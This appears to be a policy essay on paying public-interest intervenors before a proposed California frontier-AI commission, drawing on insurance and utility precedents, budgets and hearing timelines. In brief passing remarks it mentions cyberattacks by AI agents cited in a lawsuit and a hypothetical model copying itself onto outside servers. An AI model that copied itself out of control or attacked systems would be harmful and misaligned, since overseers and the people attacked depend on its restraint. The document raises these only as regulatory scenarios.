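Consumer Watchdog replies that its work saved policyholders more than $6 billion from 2002 to 2024 and cost less than 25 cents for every $100 saved. It also says it challenged only about 160 applications in 21 years, whereas the department approved more than 4,000 filings in 2024. The department's *Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara Response to letter opposing transparency and accountability reforms* (2026) claims $6.6 billion in savings from 2019 to 2025 and credits the department's own experts, not "duplicative filings or fee-driven participation".

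Neither total shows what intervenors achieved. Consumer Watchdog's $492 million figure for State Farm is the difference between what the company requested and what it got, so it relies on the same weak baseline that Michigan's board used. The department doesn't show what its staff would have done if nobody had challenged them. The two totals also cover overlapping years, so both sides may be claiming some of the same savings.

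Lara announced new rules in September 2025 and released an amended version in February 2026 (Fuchs, 2026, *The Department of Insurance Continues Rulemaking to Address Intervenor Compensation*). In June, Consumer Watchdog (2026) announced that he had withdrawn the proposal and would have to redo it. The final version, summarised in the California Department of Insurance's *Notice of New Regulation Effective August 11, 2026* (2026), took effect on 11 August.

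Non-profit intervenors must now file their latest financial return, disclose any conflicts of interest from the past 24 months, and give evidence of how they find out what consumers think. An AI fund could copy all three requirements. The third is similar to what Hydro One asked for in Ontario.

The rules on fees are more worrying. The commissioner can reduce an award for work that was duplicative, excessive or "non-substantive", or that did not seem reasonably necessary to a fair resolution when the group did it. Judging necessity based on what was known at the time is fairer than using hindsight, but the commissioner still applies these loose standards after the group has spent its money. Consumer Watchdog adds that the rules no longer require insurers who challenge a fee to disclose what they spent on the same case. Without that figure, it is hard to judge whether an intervenor's bill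 is excessive.

A regulator can also leave the payment rules alone and reduce the number of cases in which anyone can intervene. In the Consumer Watchdog release *Insurance Commissioner Silences Public Input on Rising Insurance Rates*, Balber (2026) accuses California Insurance Commissioner Lara of doing this in October through an alternative process for approving rates. Lara's term is ending, and his elected successor, Jane Kim, plans to review the changes, according to *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms* (Jergler, 2026).

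### Officials who choose their critics

An official who decides whether to pay intervenors can favour the agreeable ones. Consumer Watchdog says Lara denied payment to it and the Consumer Federation of California in 2025 after faulting them for "adversarial" and "sustained opposition" to his department's policies. If that was the reason, it is a serious warning sign, because opposing the department is part of an intervenor's job. In its comments on the draft rules, Consumer Watchdog (2025) accuses an earlier commissioner, Chuck Quackenbush, of derailing public participation with a similar crackdown in the 1990s.

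The Wisconsin advocates who complained to Westbrook and colleagues about their utility commissioners' politics were describing a milder version of the same problem.

Judges inside an agency may offer little protection. Sumagaysay (2026) reports in *Fired judge's lawsuit alleges California was illegally approving insurance rate hikes* that Kristin Rosi, the insurance department's former chief administrative law judge, sued Lara and his former special counsel in September. She alleges that officials retaliated against her for refusing to change her rulings, and her lawyer says they told her not to hold hearings. The department declined to comment. Under the August rules, the department's judges have no jurisdiction over a complete rate application until the commissioner calls a hearing or hands them the case.

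Sumagaysay notes that Lara has also accepted donations from the insurance industry. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this doesn't prove that insurers captured him. Insurers had been pulling out of California, and a commissioner who wanted homeowners to be able to buy cover might have approved larger rate increases without any donation.

A separate board like Michigan's would avoid much of this argument. The governor, the legislature and the public advocate could each appoint some of its members for fixed terms. The statute should forbid the board to consider whether a group opposed the agency's policies, and it should require the board to explain its decisions in writing and allow groups to appeal them. A legislature could still deeply cut the board's budget, as Ohio's did to its consumer advocate, but it would have to do so openly, and the cut would affect every group at once.

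### Donors with a fixed view of AI

Some wealthy donors think advanced AI could kill everyone, and others think delaying it will lead to deaths it could have prevented. Both groups may sincerely want to help the public. But Carpenter and Moss note that activists can value a good such as safety more highly than the public does, so groups outside industry can capture a regulator too.

Donors on both sides of the debate over AI regulation already try to influence American policy. Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about catastrophic risks from AI, funded a programme that placed fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would support candidates who opposed what it called misguided regulation. One of Wei's interviewees said that many elected officials took the announcement as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose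 AI.

Donors would probably influence an AI agency mainly by affecting which questions it considers. If one foundation pays for five of the six groups in a case and all five study biological weapons, the agency may receive five good reports on that subject and nothing about AI's effects on job applicants. This could happen even if every group is independent and correct. A donor who thinks the danger is exaggerated could likewise fill a case with studies of the harm caused by delay.

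The fund should not exclude groups for holding strong views, since intervenors are supposed to argue for one side. But groups should name any donor who provides more than a tenth of their income. When the board judges whether a case has enough variety, it could count groups with the same main donor as one voice and spend its next grant on an issue that no donor has taken up. The board should insist on donors' names. Wei and colleagues, for example, disclose that "gifts from RAND supporters" paid for their study, but a reader can't tell from this whether a supporter had a stake in the subject.

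### Would a regulator give every interest a veto?

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that many interests besides AI companies would try to sway a central regulator. Dickinson fears the largest technology companies, but Ball notes that they have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors. He also worries about the professions and industries whose income AI threatens, including teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies.

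A central regulator would give all of them one place to lobby for rules that make AI slower to develop or less useful. They might ask, for example, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball thinks that elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly. Instead of a central regulator, he proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify AI companies. Companies that joined would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

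Intervention rights could worsen the problem he describes. Each new party could submit evidence, question witnesses and appeal, and the fund would pay for some of their lawyers.

However, these professions already have lawyers and lobbyists and will use them whether or not there is a hearing. A medical association can tell an official in a private meeting that a diagnostic model is dangerous without mentioning its members' incomes, but in a hearing it has to file evidence and answer questions. A funded group could represent patients who cannot get a doctor's appointment and ask whether the model is more dangerous than having no diagnosis. Without the fund, the agency might hear only from the association and the company.

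This makes influence easier to see but does not stop it from causing delay. If the agency heard objections from ten parties one after another, and each took two weeks to resolve, a release would wait twenty weeks. The agency would need a fixed deadline and a list of issues limited to the harms named in its statute, which should not include lost professional income. The fund's test of need should also exclude wealthy associations.

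With those limits, funded intervention probably reduces the risk of hidden influence more than it increases delay. Ball's objection would be much stronger against a regulator with power over every effect of AI on society, because almost any interest could then find an issue to contest. He accepts that these pressures will arise under any approach. His own plan would let companies choose their certifier, which gives them a reason to choose a lenient one, so it includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Some of Wei's interviewees already doubted that AI auditors were independent enough.

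### What the safeguards cost

No single safeguard works against every route to capture, and several could drive away people who understand frontier models.

| Safeguard | Works best against | Does little about | Cost in expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on one group's share of the fund | Dominance by a repeat intervenor | Gifts and jobs from companies | Experienced groups take fewer cases |
| Independent board | Officials who reward allies | Donors who set the agenda | Members know the case less well than its judge does |
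| Disclosure | Gifts, side benefits and shared donors | Friendships and shared assumptions | Small, unless it scares off donors |
| Cooling-off period | Jobs as a reward | Gifts to groups | Experts who want industry careers stay away |
| Rotation | Boards that grow too close to groups or companies | Money from any source | Members leave once they have learned the subject |

Disclosure is the cheapest safeguard, and an AI fund should require it from the start. But most of Wei's interviewees doubted that transparency would be enough to restrain companies, and it may also deter donors who fear legal pressure. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it and demanded information about their funding. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them, but the groups called it intimidation. To protect people who make small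 donations, such as $50, groups could give the board a full list of donors but publish only the names of large ones.

An independent board is also worth the drawbacks, because the agency's judge can still tell it in writing what each group contributed. The board would lose little if the judge's account were advisory rather than binding.

A cap on one group's share of awards should apply only when other qualified groups have asked for the money. If California had limited each group to a quarter of all awards from 2008 to 2012, TURN would have received $6.3 million less. Other groups might have used that money to bring in new points of view, but it is also possible that nobody would have done the work.

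A long cooling-off period could do the most damage, because it might deter experts from working for intervenors at all. Suppose an expert earns $200,000 a year from intervenors and could earn $600,000 at a frontier company. A one-year ban on joining the company would cost her $400,000, even if she kept her old job in the meantime. A six-month ban would halve that loss. The ban should cover only companies whose cases she had worked on, but there are only about five frontier companies, so a busy specialist might soon be barred from all of them.

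Rotation suits the board better than it suits the experts. If five members each serve a single five-year term and one leaves every year, they will have about two and a half years' experience on average, which should be enough to judge budgets and plans. Rotating the experts would lose expertise that intervenors already struggle to find, and it would benefit a company by moving its most experienced critic to another case.

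## A worked scheme for a frontier AI commission

In December 2025 Alexander Oldham, a Californian, filed a ballot initiative to create a state commission with power over frontier AI companies. He amended it on 5 January 2026, and the California Secretary of State (2026) cleared it for signature gathering on 4 February. Initiative 25-0034 needed 546,651 valid signatures, but Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* records its withdrawal on 26 February, before any vote. The 28-page text is still useful because it sets out deadlines, fees and penalties in enough detail to test an intervenor scheme.

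### How the commission would have worked

*California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) proposed a seven-member California AI Safety Commission. Each frontier AI company would have written a protection plan covering lost jobs, safety, human control of AI, democratic integrity and concentrated power. Each year the commission would have certified companies that met "demonstrated best practices", meaning feasible measures that at least one frontier company had already put in place.

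Certification determined how quickly a company could make a "capability expansion", such as releasing a model with dangerous new abilities. A certified company had to give only 14 days' notice, and only an emergency order could stop the expansion. Uncertified companies had to give 45 days' notice and assess the likely harms themselves. The commission could then write its own harm assessment, but it had to give the company 15 days to answer a draft. If the commission missed its deadlines, the expansion counted as approved.

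The commission could delay an uncertified company for up to 180 days. It would first have to find that the company's plan was materially inadequate, that a certified company had shown that something better was feasible, that the gap created a material risk, and that delay was needed to stop the company getting ahead of better-protected competitors. It could not delay the whole industry, or delay any company for lacking a safeguard that no company had tried.

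California residents, company employees and public-interest organisations could sue over ongoing violations after giving the company 30 days to fix them. They had no right to join the commission's review or to see its draft assessment.

Suppose a later version added an intervenor scheme. It would give affected groups party status, open the company's files to their approved experts under protective orders, pay the groups' costs as they arose, and restrict private contact from the day the company filed. The commission would have to answer the groups' main evidence in writing.

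Most of this would have to be in the statute. California agencies can already open their adjudicative hearings to intervenors by regulation, under a Government Code section reproduced by FindLaw. But the presiding officer can refuse a group whose presence would impair the "orderly and prompt conduct" of the case, and nobody can appeal that judgment. When the commission has only 45 days, almost any extra party could seem likely to cause delay. The initiative also reserved the commission's money for "administering this Act", which a company could argue excludes paying its opponents. And it made unauthorised disclosure by commission staff a crime, so few staff would show a file to an outside expert unless the law plainly allowed it.

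### What a group could do in fourteen days

If the company in the security-model case were certified, party status would help the patients' group very little. If the group sent questions on the day the company gave notice, and the company took ten working days to answer, as utilities often do, the answers would arrive on the day the company released the model.

The commission would also have trouble acting in time. California's open-meeting law normally requires a body with several members to publish its agenda ten calendar days before it meets (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). To vote on day 14, the commission would have to list the case by day 4. A majority of the commissioners also could not settle the matter privately by email or through a go-between.

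In those four days, the group would need to find substantial evidence of a "clear and present danger" of catastrophic harm, or of something equally urgent. Until the commission wrote its own definition, catastrophic harm would include ten deaths that the model had directly caused or was about to cause. Evidence that hospitals take eleven months to repair their software would not meet that standard.

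### A contested release, day by day

The schedule below assumes that the company files for a general release, that the patients' group has shown it qualifies for funding, and that the group's experts have signed the protective order. The group would have more time if the company were uncertified.

| Day | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company files its notice, and the commission publishes it | Filing in the initiative; publication added |
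| 2 | The patients' group applies for party status and a grant | Added |
| 4 | The commission admits the group, a board approves $130,000, and the group's experts get the files | Added |
| 7 | The group sends its only round of questions | Added |
| 12 | The company answers | Added |
| 17 | The group files its evidence | Added |
| 20 | Staff send the company and the group a draft harm assessment | Initiative, but only for the company |
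| 34 | The commission publishes the agenda for its vote | Open-meeting law |
| 35 | The company and the group reply to the draft | Initiative, but only for the company |
| 38 | Both sides question witnesses at a one-day hearing | Added |
| 41 | Staff finish the assessment and answer the group's main evidence | Assessment in the initiative; answer added |
| 44 | Members of the public comment, and the commissioners vote | Open-meeting law |
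| 45 | The release may go ahead if the commission has not objected | Initiative |
| 74 | The group reports on its work | Added |
| 104 | The board pays the last 15 per cent of the grant | Added |

The group's experts have 13 days with the files before they must submit evidence. That is enough time to discover that the company tested only fully updated hospital systems, but probably not enough to repeat the tests on old ones. The schedule also depends on the staff sending the draft on time. If they sent it a week late, on day 27, the company's reply would be due on day 42. That would leave no time for a hearing and give the staff two days to finish the assessment.

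When time runs short, the group's best option may be to urge the commission to request more information rather than object. One clause of the initiative suggests that such a request, like an objection, prevents automatic approval. The commission could ask, for example, how the model performs against ten-year-old equipment. It couldn't keep making requests indefinitely, because the company could ask a court to stop excessive ones.

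The group's figures on slow repairs would help prove that the release is risky. But to win a delay, the group would also need evidence that a certified competitor had done better, for example by limiting its security model to vetted users for six months. The commission could then delay the general release for up to 180 days and name a similar period of vetted use as the remedy. The company could end the delay by adopting the remedy, and the commission would have to rule within 30 days on whether it had done so.

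The group wants eleven months but would probably get about six, because that is how long the competitor took and roughly the longest delay the initiative allowed.

The award stage is much faster than in California's present system for utility cases. Under the schedule above, the group would receive its last payment two months after the vote. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) lists 136 claims pending on 3 August, the oldest dating from January 2023.

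### Intervening before the release

The group could achieve more at the yearly certification. The initiative set no deadline for reviewing a protection plan, so the commission could allow 90 days, twice as long as for an uncertified release. The group would not know which models the company planned to release, but it could ask for a condition that applied to all of them. For example, whenever a model could find unknown flaws in medical software, the company might have to warn hospital suppliers and release the model to vetted users first.

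Such a condition would already bind the company when it gave its 14 days' notice. If the company materially broke the condition, the commission could fine it up to 15 per cent of its California revenue for the period of the violation, and the group could sue. A company would have good reason to accept a reasonable condition, since losing certification would mean longer notice periods and possible delay orders.

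The commission would judge each plan against the best existing practice in the industry. If all five companies released their security models to everyone at once, the group would have no better example to point to. This could happen without the companies conspiring, as long as none of them adopted a better practice first.

The group could address this problem when the commission wrote its standards. The commission had to define capability expansions and catastrophic harm by regulation, and to specify best practices and approved ways of meeting them. It could also create a category of high-risk expansions that needed its advance approval. Under California's ordinary rulemaking procedure, the public has at least 45 days to comment, and the agency must respond to each objection. The group could argue that models able to disable hospitals belong in the high-risk category. Certified companies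 would reply that another clause let their expansions proceed unless the commission issued an emergency order, so the drafters would need to say which clause prevailed.

One successful comment would affect every company, and the commission would have to review its technical definitions at least once a year. Timing matters most at the start, because the initiative's temporary definition of a frontier system would expire 150 days after the commission began work. If a group waited for its first contested release, most of the important definitions would already be written.

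A fund should therefore pay for work on standards first and certification second, and keep what remains for individual releases.

### A budget of $3 million

The initiative would have charged each company up to 0.5 per cent of its California revenue every year, with a maximum of $20 million. If five companies each paid the maximum and intervenors received 3 per cent, they would have

5 × $20 million × 0.03 = $3 million a year.

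At the full rate, a company would pay $20 million only if it earned at least $4 billion in California. The 3 per cent share is also an assumption, since the initiative set aside no money for intervenors.

The budget assumes that lawyers and experts cost $650 an hour on average, roughly what Consumer Watchdog charges in insurance cases, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2026). AI specialists may cost more. The budget also assumes that each engineer in the shared technical office costs $300,000 a year, about the same as a position in the office of California's utility advocate. The hours and the number of groups are guesses.

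| Use | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for standards | Three groups, 200 hours each | $390,000 |
| Grants for certification | Two groups for each of five companies, 100 hours each | $650,000 |
| Grants for contested releases | Two releases, two groups each, 200 hours per group | $520,000 |
| Emergency reserve | About 138 hours | $90,000 |
| Technical office | Three engineers, plus $150,000 for equipment and security | $1,050,000 |
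| Administration | 10 per cent of the fund | $300,000 |
| Total | | $3,000,000 |

In a contested release, 200 hours would cover two experts for 70 hours each and a lawyer for 60. That is modest compared with utility cases. On the California Public Utilities Commission's list, seven groups claimed $1.39 million for one set of four joined applications, an average of about $199,000 each. TURN's largest pending claim, for $2.8 million, would use nearly all of the AI fund.

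The budget covers only two contested releases, although five companies might make a few dozen important ones a year. Three engineers could run a reading room and check some of the companies' tests, but they could not repeat all of them. If the board had to make cuts, it should spare the technical office, because every group uses that office's results.

The fund might also receive far less than $3 million. California's Legislative Analyst's Office estimated in *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. A commission that needed $30 million would have little reason to collect $100 million, and the fund's 3 per cent would then be only $900,000. After 10 per cent for administration, the board could pay for the work on standards and six certification grants, but the remaining $30,000 would not cover engineers or contested releases.

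At the initiative's minimum charge of $50,000 per company, five companies would pay $250,000 and intervenors would get $7,500, enough for less than twelve hours' work. The statute should therefore guarantee a sum in dollars, such as $2 million a year, and let the percentage vary.

Charging the company in each case would be a risky substitute. *Court of Appeal Again Rejects CPUC Intervenor Compensation Award* (Goodin Macbride Administrative Law Blog, 2018) describes a small Californian water company whose 500 customers had to cover an intervenor's award of $76,484, about $153 each, for a position most of them opposed. Such a sum would be trivial for the largest AI companies but might strain a new company with little revenue.

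Intervenors could receive money early if the statute allowed it. A company earning more than $1 billion in California would have paid $5 million on registering, to be credited against its first yearly charge. A 3 per cent share of five such payments would give intervenors $750,000, nearly twice the budget for work on standards.

### When the case goes wrong

Suppose the company withdraws its notice on day 30, after the patients' group has submitted its evidence. Only the last 15 per cent of the group's grant would be at risk, and a clause covering withdrawn cases would protect that too. California's utility commission once had its own flexible rule, dating from 1981, for paying intervenors in cases that ended early. But the legislature did not adopt that rule when it rewrote the payment law in 1992, as the California Court of Appeal noted in the AT&T dispute.

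The group might still lose the use of its work if the company withdraws its application. In the AT&T case, the parties had made more than 250 filings in about six months when the company gave up its merger. Hecht (2012, *Decision Dismissing Proceeding*) first proposed, in a draft ruling, making the record available in later related cases, as the commission had done after an earlier failed merger. Telephone companies objected that this could breach the protective order, and Hecht dropped the idea because the commission itself had required the parties to use that order. An AI commission could avoid the problem by writing into every protective order that the record may be used again if the company files for the same model or a close successor.

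The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) adopted a rule requiring some applicants to post a bond guaranteeing intervenors' costs, according to the Goodin Macbride Administrative Law Blog. Critics argued that the CPUC could charge only public utilities, and that a rejected applicant would never become one. An AI statute could remove doubt about the AI commission's authority by allowing it to require a bond from anyone who files a notice.

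A disagreement between two funded groups is less of a failure, but it can waste scarce time. Suppose a group for patients of large city hospitals wants the security model released quickly, because those hospitals have staff who can use it to find flaws. The original patients' group speaks mainly for rural hospitals, which have no such staff, and wants a delay. The Government Code section on intervention lets a presiding officer make intervenors combine their evidence and questions. Doing so here would hide the main fact the commission needs to know, that the release would help some patients and endanger others.

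The officer should require the groups to agree on common facts, such as the technical office's test results, and then give each group its own time at the hearing. Two groups that want the same outcome for the same reasons can share a lawyer. The commission might respond to the city and rural groups by giving hospitals early access while delaying the general release, which neither group may have requested at first.

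An emergency order would test the scheme hardest. Suppose criminals use the model to shut down several hospitals after its general release. The initiative allowed the commission to act immediately, but the order would expire within 14 days unless the commission held an evidentiary hearing and issued written findings. The commission could then extend the order for up to 60 days. The company could get a first court hearing within 72 hours of challenging the order.

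It is unclear how seven commissioners could lawfully issue an immediate order. The open-meeting law allows emergency meetings at about an hour's notice only when public facilities are disrupted or threatened with disruption. That might cover an attack on public hospitals, but it might not cover a model copying itself onto a private company's servers. The open-meeting law does not apply to decisions by a single official, so the statute could let the executive director issue the first order and leave any extension to the commissioners.

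The commission would have to publish its agenda by day 3 to vote on an extension at a regular meeting on day 13. The patients' group could not find an expert, get a grant and read the files in the remaining ten days. It could take part only if the board had already chosen it as a standby group and its expert already had clearance. The $90,000 reserve would cover one such case. The group could tell the commission which hospitals were still closed and whether any were using the model to defend themselves. If any were, it might ask for an exception for their security staff.

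### Relying on lawsuits alone

People who want to restrain AI companies can sue without waiting for a commission. On 12 November 2026 four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, Swenson (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on California's general law against unlawful and unfair business practices. It cites cyberattacks by the companies' AI agents and the companies' own warnings about catastrophe.

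The plaintiffs are seeking more than the commission could have ordered, since the initiative prohibited delaying every company at once. Their lawsuit also needs no new statute, and if it goes ahead they can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. But private plaintiffs using this law must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In 2023 California's supreme court accepted that an organisation can meet this test if it diverted staff time to fighting the practice. That helps non-profits, but the companies can still dispute whether a plaintiff meets the test before the court considers safety.

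California's courts aim to finish ordinary civil cases within two years. If a lawsuit took 3,000 hours of work by lawyers and experts, which is less than one person working full time for those two years, it would cost

3,000 × $650 = $1.95 million.

The same money would pay for fifteen groups to take part in 45-day reviews. A court can order a losing company to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers when the case benefits the public, but plaintiffs who lose would pay their own costs. A judge can issue a temporary order within weeks, though probably not on a question as large as whether to freeze an industry.

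Intervention delays companies by a short and predictable time. The 45-day schedule adds nothing to the wait the initiative already required. Moving a certified company's high-risk release from 14 days' notice to 45 would add 31 days. A lawsuit adds no delay unless a judge grants an order, which could stop several companies for months or years.

The initiative's own right to sue would not have replaced intervention either. If a company broke a rule on the day of a release, a group could give notice that day but could not sue for another 30 days, during which the company could fix the problem. If the company had followed the rules and the commission had let its deadline pass, there would be no violation to sue over, and the patients' group could still lose even if it proved in court that hospitals needed eleven months.

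If patients sued for damages after an attack, the company might be unable to pay. The non-profits' complaint quotes a warning in Anthropic's share-offering documents that a catastrophic incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover.

Lawsuits would still be useful when a company ignored a clear condition the commission had set, or when the commission refused to enforce its own rules. A group that had helped write the condition at certification would already know what the company had promised, and could send its 30-day notice as soon as the company broke that promise.
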